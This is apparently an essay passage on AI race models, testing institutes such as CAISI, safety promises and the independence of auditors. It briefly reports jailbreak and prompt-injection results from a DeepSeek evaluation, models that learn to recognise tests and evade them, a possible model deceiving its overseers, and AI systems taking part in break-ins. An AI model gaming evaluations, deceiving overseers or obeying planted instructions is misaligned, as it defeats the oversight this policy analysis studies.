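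*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of a race between two states, a slight lead only makes a state more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much more likely. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 99% when decisiveness is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' rule is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees victory.

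Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. This makes sense, because a state has less reason to risk disaster for a small lead if that lead barely changes its chances.

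The American atomic bomb project shows how uncertainty about a rival can speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the project's haste to not knowing how far Germany had progressed. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers still have to find an idea that works. Training a larger version of last year's model looks like the first case, but a change in method could overturn a lead built on computing power. So a state can't safely assume it knows whether publishing capability scores will calm its rivals or provoke them.

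The two models also differ on who can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. They attribute this to a public-good effect, since each state relies partly on the other's caution. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that including the loser's safety is more realistic, because an AI system doesn't need to be the world's best to break into a company.

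Whether the lagging state takes the risk also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A test that shows such a laggard it is still behind could therefore reduce the danger.

These results all concern information about capability. An evaluation can also reveal that a state's own AI system is dangerous. Neither of the two main race models includes this possibility, because their players already know exactly how much risk they are taking. A government that learns its system is riskier than it thought may slow down even in a close race. An institute worried about the race could therefore publish its safety findings and withhold precise capability scores, although many tests, such as whether a system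 can break into a network, measure both safety and capability.

### When restraint serves a state's own interest

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the rewards of winning the AI race, and that a state which races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, racing may not be in a state's own interest, even without considering the rest of the world. The paper therefore rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by racing whatever the other does.

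*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this with two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. Superintelligence here means an AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. The model also includes the frontrunner's lead, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

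In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, total disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. The important change Roussel and colleagues make is to let catastrophe be much worse than losing. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the harm from catastrophe to be any number.

The formulas give three outcomes for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (losing is worth 0) with low uncertainty. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses even if the other doesn't. In between, the states are again in a weakest-link game, where the result depends on trust because each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.

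Pausing is easier when states are more uncertain about how to build superintelligence, because cutting corners then gives them less of an advantage. If that uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A big lead, however, can stop the laggard from pausing. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning.

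The model shows that a pause can be rational without altruism, which counters the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. Whether a pause is rational today depends on numbers that nobody knows. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, and gained correspondingly less speed, even a mutual pause between evenly matched states would be stable only if catastrophe were at least about 2.9 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of researchers, and they admit that such estimates are very uncertain. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

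They also argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. But even Britain's institute costs only about £66 million a year, whereas a state that paused might lose its lead, so founding an institute is weak evidence that a state would be willing to pause. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

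Evaluation could affect states' choices by changing what governments believe. If both states concluded from a test that catastrophe was more likely or worse than they had thought, they could go from racing to each being willing to pause if the other did. Each would still need a way to check that the other had paused.

### People playing the race

Most of these models assume that players calculate correctly and choose once. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts) criticised the 2013 model for leaving out how teams adapt to each other over time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a later experiment that put people in such a race.

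The researchers recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both played Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

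Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two.

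The researchers preregistered two predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other groups.

The scoring may explain part of the first failure. In a nine-round game in the 90% group against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. If he plays Unsafe once, he wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 points. In the 60% group the same move carries a risk of about 7%, so in both groups a player can win at far below the maximum risk.

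The title's claim about falling behind comes from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the main analysis, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply from a player who had just played Safe, at an average race position. But when a second analysis, in the supplement, accounted for some pairs playing more dangerously than others throughout, the estimated effect was less than half as large and only marginally significant. The evidence on race position is weaker still. Being ahead made players who had been safe more cautious, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the main analysis.

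The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, but little to the claim that falling behind causes it. It can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had a rival. Its setbacks hurt only the player who had them, while the race models are about disasters that hit everyone. The players were strangers playing for £2, whereas governments have advisers, institutional memory and the option of talking to each other. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, but real developers can hide theirs. An experiment that hid the choices from some pairs and showed them to others would be more informative about evaluation institutions.

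### Testing a rival's models

A state can also use evaluation against its competitors. The American centre's tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the centre didn't need the company's permission.

The centre compared the three DeepSeek models with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. The centre found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

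In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did.

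Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer who modifies open models, accused the agency of demonising DeepSeek and said it had found no spyware or back door in the models.

Both readings are partly right. A company that wants an AI agent to handle its email needs to know that the agent obeys strangers, regardless of who publishes the finding or why. The absence of a back door doesn't make that agent safe. But the choice of tests favoured the conclusion that Lutnick wanted. The centre counted Chinese political narratives but not American ones. It could also have given more weight to the advantages of open weights, such as letting a buyer run the model on his own computers without sending data to the developer.

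A country choosing between American and Chinese models can't treat the centre as neutral, because the US government runs it and wants American companies to win. That affects which numbers the centre collects and publishes, though it doesn't make them wrong. If the government lifted its reported ban on publishing the centre's assessments only for those that found faults in rivals' models, foreign readers couldn't tell from the centre's silence whether American models had faults too.

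The evaluation could also affect the race. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, news of a large American lead might make both countries compete less, at least if the race isn't very decisive. But if the Chinese government dismisses the report as propaganda, it will learn nothing from it about the size of the gap. Other countries could find out more by repeating the tests. DeepSeek's weights are public, so an institute in Singapore or Brazil could run the jailbreak tests on its own computers, add questions about American political claims, and see which results it can reproduce.

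## When does an institution make safety promises believable?

A foreign government that can't simply trust an American evaluation has even more reason to question an American promise to act on the results. It needs to know what the United States will do when a model fails the evaluation, and by then the United States may want to release the model anyway.

### A promise that becomes inconvenient

In the running example, a host that gets 60% of the benefit and bears 20% of the harm loses 0.01 units per model by testing models and blocking those that fail, while the rest of the world gains 2.66. If other states gave the host 0.1 units per model, in cash or trade concessions, everyone would be better off.

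The host has a small incentive to release models that fail the test. Of the 135 models that fail, 40 are dangerous, so releasing a failed model does 29.6 units of harm on average and brings 10 units of benefit. The host would get 6 units of the benefit and bear 5.93 of the harm, a gain of 0.07, while the other states would lose 19.7. If the other states have already paid, the host releases the model. They can predict this, so they don't pay and the host doesn't test. The states therefore lose a deal worth 2.65 units per model because the host would gain 0.07 units on about one model in seven.

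The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and sincerely announces that it won't build dams there. People know the government will protect any houses once they are built, so they build anyway.

Paying the host only after it has blocked a model just moves the problem, because the other states could then keep their money. They could instead pay as they go and stop for good if the host breaks its promise. The host would then lose 0.09 units on every later model, which is more than the 0.07 it gained. But some failed models are much more tempting than the average one:

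| Benefit of a failed model | Host's gain from release | Other states' gain | World's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | −19.7 | −19.6 |
| 15 | 3.07 | −17.7 | −14.6 |
| 20 | 6.07 | −15.7 | −9.6 |
| 30 | 12.07 | −11.7 | 0.4 |

If the model is twice as useful as usual, the host gains 6.07 units by releasing it. The threat of losing future payments would deter the host only if the host cared about the next 67 models, or nearly seven years at ten releases a year. Few governments expect to be in office that long. A promise that depends on future payments may therefore fail for the models that developers most want to release, even if it holds for ordinary ones.

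### Who promises what to whom

A government can also promise its own citizens that it will block dangerous models. Citizens can vote against a government that breaks this promise, and in some cases they can sue. The promise is believable when breaking it would hurt them. For example, a host that bears 40% of the harm loses 5.85 units when it releases an average failed model. Ministers may still be tempted to break the promise, since the jobs may arrive before the next election and the harm after it, but voters and courts have reason to enforce it.

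If the host bears only 20% of the harm, its citizens gain from the release. They have no selfish reason to punish the government for breaking a promise to foreigners, and may punish it for keeping a very useful model off the market. Democratic accountability can therefore make a promise to other states less believable. Those states need leverage, such as a payment they can stop or a market they can close, and a way to find out what the host has done.

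A developer makes safety promises to customers, governments and competitors. It may lose customers or staff if it breaks one, but its board can change the promise unless a law or contract prevents this.

### Putting the promise into law

A statute makes a state's promise harder to break because repeal takes time and legislators have to vote on it in public. An executive order offers much less protection. Biden's AI order required developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A foreign government that had relied on the order lost its assurance that same day. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump created a voluntary review 17 months later.

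A legal duty also needs someone who can enforce it, so the statute would have to say who can sue. If it says only that the Commerce Secretary shall test frontier models, a foreign ministry probably can't sue him for failing to do so, and an American citizen might struggle to show that an untested model had harmed her.

Legislators can also decide before a test what happens if a model fails it. For example, they might require a model that gives amateurs usable instructions for making a nerve agent to stay off the market until the developer repairs it. Nobody knows yet whose model will fail, so no company is lobbying to save a particular product.

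The American government had no such published rule when it took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable out of public access in June 2026. *Who is Chris Fall?*, in the Financial Express, cites a Politico report that Fall, then director of the American testing centre, was in talks with Anthropic about restoring access. When the head of a testing body also negotiates over a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model came back because it was safer or because the company had bargained well. The episode showed other states that the United States can block a model, but didn't assure them that it would do so again.

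Fixing the consequence of failure gives officials a reason to interfere with the test instead. An official who can't change what happens to a failed model may still be able to lower the pass mark, drop an awkward question or order a second run, so it also matters who judges the result.

### Giving the decision to someone else

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) that governments delegate for two reasons. One is to save effort or use somebody's expertise, and the ideal delegate then does what the government would have done. The other is to make a promise believable. An obedient delegate can't do this, because everyone expects the government to tell her to break the promise. She needs different priorities from the government's and the freedom to act on them.

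In the ordinary case, a director who weighed harm just 2% more heavily than the host government would block every failed model. To block a failed model that was twice as useful, she would have to weigh harm about twice as heavily as the government does.

Central banks are the best-studied example. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that among rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation from 1955 to 1988 and no worse growth. Adam Posen objected that strong financial industries may have caused both the low inflation and the independence. Bennett McCallum argued that delegation only relocates the problem, since the government still has to keep its promise to leave the bank alone. He is right in principle, but for a government, interfering with an independent institution may be slower and more visible than reversing its own policy, provided the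 law protects the institution's budget and its leader's job.

Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, both protections in 2010. The president could dismiss its director only for cause during a five-year term, and its funding came from the central bank instead of annual appropriations. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the director, and the new acting head told the central bank that the bureau wouldn't take its next payment. Protected funding does little to keep an agency independent if the president can appoint someone who refuses the money. An American testing body whose single director could block releases would probably have the same weakness, even if the law protected the director's tenure.

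### The American centre in 2026

The American testing centre, now called CAISSI, has neither protection. Renaming it twice changed little, but in 2026 the White House gained a good deal of control over it without any change in the law.

Collin Burns became the centre's director in April, and the White House asked him to resign within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall succeeded him and left in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official's claim that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. If so, his departure is weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's. Since Fall left, the head of NIST has run the centre alongside his main job.

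The White House also controlled what the centre published. In May it told the centre to remove an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put Trump's executive order into effect. In November, after the order's 60-day deadline had passed, the Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

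The risk of exposure can give a host more reason to keep its promise. Suppose a host would lose 1 unit if others discovered that it had released a failed model. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss is only 0.05 units, less than the 0.07 it gains from the release. At 10%, the expected loss is 0.1 units, so the host keeps its promise. Outside observers can therefore help, but only if someone will penalise the host when they report a broken promise. The centre stayed quiet even after journalists and members of Congress noticed its silence.

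A law requiring the centre to publish its verdicts would have been harder to get around, because the White House would have had to break it or persuade Congress to change it. The government may have had good security reasons for withholding some findings, but the law could have let it withhold technical details as long as it published whether the model had passed.

In October the White House was planning to bring in three senior officials from the centre, who would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a report by The Information cited by CNA. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the government had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office.

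There is a serious argument for moving the centre closer to the president's advisers. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In June a national security memo had left the centre out of its section on AI threats, even though the centre was the government's main tester of AI models. The move might therefore bring the centre more influence as well as more money.

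But this is an argument for Majone's first kind of delegation, in which the government wants useful advice. It doesn't make the centre's findings more believable to outsiders. No public evidence shows that the White House has altered a finding, but a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the centre still has to consider how easily the White House could alter one, and an informal reporting line may leave no record. It might help to have a few staff advise the White House while a director with a statutory duty to publish signs the findings. The House bill would write the centre into law, which would make it harder to abolish but wouldn't by itself protect its director or its reports.

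### Britain's institute

The UK institute's legal position is no stronger. It has no statute of its own, so ministers could replace its head or stop its reports. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make it an arm's-length body and turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, but neither change has happened.

The institute has nevertheless kept publishing, and governments of two parties have funded it, which gives other states some reason to trust it. But Britain has rarely had to choose between standing by a test result and protecting the profits of an important British developer, so nobody knows whether its ministers would stand by the result.

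Britain has done more to protect its budget forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility, a statutory body since 2011, publishes independent forecasts of the public finances. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without one, and investors sold British government debt. The cuts probably mattered more than the missing forecast, but its absence was conspicuous. A 2024 law requires the office to produce its own assessment if a government does this again. A similar law could require an AI institute to report on any major model released without its assessment, even if it could report only that it had not been allowed to run its tests.

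### Two promises without an enforcer

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling increasingly capable models. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

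A pause hurts a developer most when its rivals are close behind or ahead, so the new condition drops the promise in the situations where it would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic may have been right to change it, because pausing alone might not make anyone safer if a less careful company would take the lead. But that was also true in 2023, so the original promise was never very believable for a close race. A legislator who had opposed a law because Anthropic had promised to restrain itself had no remedy when the company changed the promise.

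California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to stop a developer from secretly breaking a promise than from openly withdrawing it.

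Developers sometimes pause without having promised to. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". It argues that developers need shared standards so that the more cautious ones don't fall behind. The pause is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than a pledge would be, because the company gave something up. But the pause followed a summer of well-publicised break-ins, and OpenAI might behave differently if it discovered a danger nobody else knew about.

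The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more parties but no enforcer. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord describes four layers of control:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment;
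- a team inside the company that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports.

The accord's text is ambiguous about how firm the commitment is. It says companies "should" adopt these controls, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, but it also says the signatories "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that a company that breaks it faces no new penalty and that the government gains no power to block its models. The company risks only damage to its reputation and pressure from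 politicians and investors.

The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". This gives companies a reason to comply if they think breaking the accord would lead to stricter rules, but Trump has repeatedly said he doesn't want regulation to stifle AI.

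On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines, CNA reports. Besides hiring auditors by the end of the year, the companies are to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise. The administration agreed to these a month after the congressional elections, which suggests that the accord was more than a campaign gesture.

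But the auditors are due to be in place before the standards they will need, and the companies will probably have a lot of influence over those standards. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry group.

### The case against binding

A government may be right to ignore the result of a poor test. Laboratory results are already an unreliable guide to real use, and Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still considers evaluations among the best evidence available.

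Suppose a law requires the host to block every model that fails the better test. Models then learn to recognise the test, so it catches only 10% of dangerous models but still fails 10% of safe ones. Blocking the failed models now causes the world a net loss of 0.5 units per model, instead of the earlier net gain of 2.65. The law would still do more good than harm if the test worked properly in one year out of six. But in the remaining years, other states would avoid only as much harm as they gave up in benefit, so the host would bear the whole loss and have good reason to want a way out of the law.

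Rules also go out of date. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the White House accord is better than years of rulemaking by agencies that move far more slowly than the technology. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before changes to economic rules take effect, so that no government could change them to escape an immediate difficulty. In AI, a test might be useless before such a delay ended. Legislators could write the duty to test and the consequence of failure into law, and let experts choose the tests. Flexible promises are also easy to misunderstand. Townhall claims that the accord requires developers to embed outside evaluators in their labs, but the accord's text requires only an external auditor or evaluator.

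Instead of accepting an absolute ban, a host could agree to pay for breaking its promise. In the example, releasing a failed model leaves the world better off only if the model brings more than about 29.6 units of benefit. If the host had to pay the other states 11.9 units for each failed model it released, it would release only failed models above that threshold, and the payment would cover the other states' losses. Nobody could calculate the right sum so exactly for a real model. The host would also have to deposit the money with a third party in advance, or its promise to pay would be no more believable than its promise to block failed models.

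The remaining objection is that an independent director can overrule politicians whom voters chose and can remove. Majone defended independent agencies for policies that can make everyone better off, but thought elected politicians should decide who gains at whose expense. Blocking a failed model that would bring 20 units of benefit leaves the host's citizens 6.07 units worse off and people abroad 15.7 units better off. An unelected official has no obvious right to make that sacrifice on the citizens' behalf. The director has a better claim if their elected government agreed to the sacrifice in exchange for something worth more to them.

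Leaving the decision to the president doesn't make it democratic if he decides in secret. Voters can't hold him responsible for releasing a model if they never learn that it failed. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that the government should explain such decisions publicly but wasn't doing so.

The Bank of England Act 1998 offers a compromise. The Bank normally sets interest rates, but the Treasury can overrule it in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury's order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. A government could keep a similar power over an AI testing body. Ministers could then allow the release of a model that failed its tests, but they would have to defend the decision in public.

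## Should public bodies or private auditors do the work?

Ministers can overrule or silence a state testing body. They have less control over a private auditor, but the auditor usually depends on the company it audits, because that company chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

### When the client pays

Suppose an auditor profits $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years. If it reports that a model failed, the developer hires another auditor and it loses $5 million. If it hides the failure and someone finds out, it loses its reputation, worth $20 million. The auditor does better by hiding the failure if the chance of discovery is below 25%. It can do this without lying, by asking easier questions or accepting the developer's explanation of an odd result.

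Financial auditors have long had a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after publishing false accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

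In the running example, the better test catches 80% of dangerous models and adds 2.65 units per model if somebody blocks every model that fails. If a private auditor uses this test but overlooks half of the failures to please its clients, the gain falls to about 1.3 units. A public body that reported every failure would achieve the same gain with a test that caught only about 51% of dangerous models. So a government can accept less skilled testers if they are honest. But if they caught only 30% of dangerous models, the gain would be 0.4 units, and the lenient auditor would be the better choice.

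An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, CNBC reports. But the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR also needs developers to give it access for future investigations. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

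### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Plants used to choose and pay these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with a different system.

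The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who got their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
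- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the economists took their own measurements and found that about 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

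The plants' emissions also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. That is modest compared with the usual differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together.

In Gujarat, better incentives for private auditors did more good than extra inspections by the state. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same economists, describes an experiment in which the state's regulator more than doubled its inspections at a random set of plants. Inspectors found more violations, but they were no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whom the regulator was most willing to punish, and average emissions didn't fall significantly.

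Much of this probably applies to AI. A state could assign evaluators to developers, pay them from a fund, and have its own testers repeat a sample of their work. Repeat testing would work well for benchmarks, because a second team can ask the same version of the model the same questions and compare the scores.

Other features of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas AI has a handful of frontier developers, few evaluators who can examine them, and hardly any agreed pass marks. Assigning evaluators at random might send biologists to check a company's network security. Two honest teams can also disagree about whether a model is trying to deceive its overseers, so a different result on a second look doesn't prove that the first team was lenient. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close, which gave owners a reason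 to care about a truthful report. An AI developer has less reason to care if nobody can act on the report.

### What other industries do

Stein and colleagues approached the question by looking at who already audits what. Stein and colleagues studied nine kinds of audit, eight in the United States and one, of large online platforms, in the EU. For each they rated seven features of the industry and the audit as low, medium or high:

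- how uncertain the risks are, judged by the length of the technical standards and how many are still in draft;
- how much harm outsiders could suffer, judged by a national risk register;
- how much the public cares, judged by the number of news search results;
- how concentrated the market is;
- how hard it is to check a company's claims, judged by how intrusive the checks are;
- how sensitive the information is, judged by how secret the government keeps it;
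- how rare the auditors' skills are, judged by their pay.

They then averaged the ratings, counting low as 1 and high as 3.

| Subject of the audit | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.4 |
| Medical software | 2.3 |
| Large online platforms | 2.0 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 |
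| Financial securities | 1.5 |
| Companies' annual accounts | 1.4 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.9 |

Public bodies do more of the work in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, while private auditors do most of it for accounts and radio devices. Stein and colleagues derived a three-step rule from this pattern.

Under one rule, a government first judges how critical an audit is, based on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to check the developer's claims and how sensitive the information is. For example, weapons experts might test whether a model will help them make a nerve agent. The possible harm is enormous, there is no standard method, and a successful attempt produces instructions that must stay secret. The rule therefore assigns this test to a public body or a private auditor appointed by the state. Neither needs to please the developer,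 and the state can require either to have security clearances.

If an audit isn't critical, the government next considers who can do it efficiently. Checking whether a developer has an emergency plan and has put somebody in charge of it requires no secret information and few rare skills. A compliance firm that already does this for banks can start sooner than a new government department, and can hire more staff if the number of developers grows.

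In the last step, the government assigns the work to whichever body has the independence, staff, skills and access it requires. For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take a direct part in tests that require access to a model's internals or that concern critical risks. Supervised private firms would handle benchmarks, governance audits and most security audits. This division is feasible because there are few developers, so a public body would have few models to test.

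The division can also change over time. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in several industries, including aviation and medical devices, learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote more standard guidelines and gradually let private auditors do more. A state could do the same with AI tests once they become routine, but it can hand over too much. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, including parts of the work on the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes in which 346 people died.

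The 737 MAX also shows the study's main weakness. Stein and colleagues recorded who does the work but, as they acknowledge, didn't measure whether it prevents harm. They assume a system works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk, but their nine cases can show at most that certain types of auditor tend to go with certain types of risk. They didn't rate financial securities high on any feature, yet bad credit ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. A government that had followed the rule in 2005 might have left credit ratings to private agencies, as governments did.

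Some of the measures are also rough. A 2,000-page technical standard may mean that a risk is poorly understood, or that engineers understand it well enough to describe it in detail. AI's rating ranges from below that of power grids to above that of nuclear plants, so the rule can justify a light private regime or a heavy public one, depending on how dangerous the reader already thinks AI is. The rule is more useful for comparing two AI tests, because the nerve agent test is more critical than the emergency plan on almost any view of AI.

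### Paying auditors for what they find

An auditor independent of the developer may still do poor work, because good testers and tools are expensive. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a model to study how a government should pay auditors if it can't tell good ones from bad ones.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the government decides how to pay the auditors. Each auditor first chooses whether to invest in good testing. In the main case, investing costs 1 unit (unrelated to the units in the running example) and lets the auditor catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. Auditors who don't invest catch no unsafe companies.

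The companies compete in pairs to bring a new AI system to market, and they see what kind of auditor they face before they decide how to behave. An unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys its winnings. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down to half the safe speed. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it faces a good auditor. Over time, auditors and companies copy whoever is doing better than they are.

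Bova et al. compare two ways to pay. With a bounty, the auditor gets 1.2 units, but only for catching unsafe companies. With a revocable fee, every auditor gets 1.2 units and has to give them back if the government discovers that it missed an unsafe company. The formulas give these average payoffs for an auditor:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Revocable fee, good auditor | Revocable fee, poor auditor |
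|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

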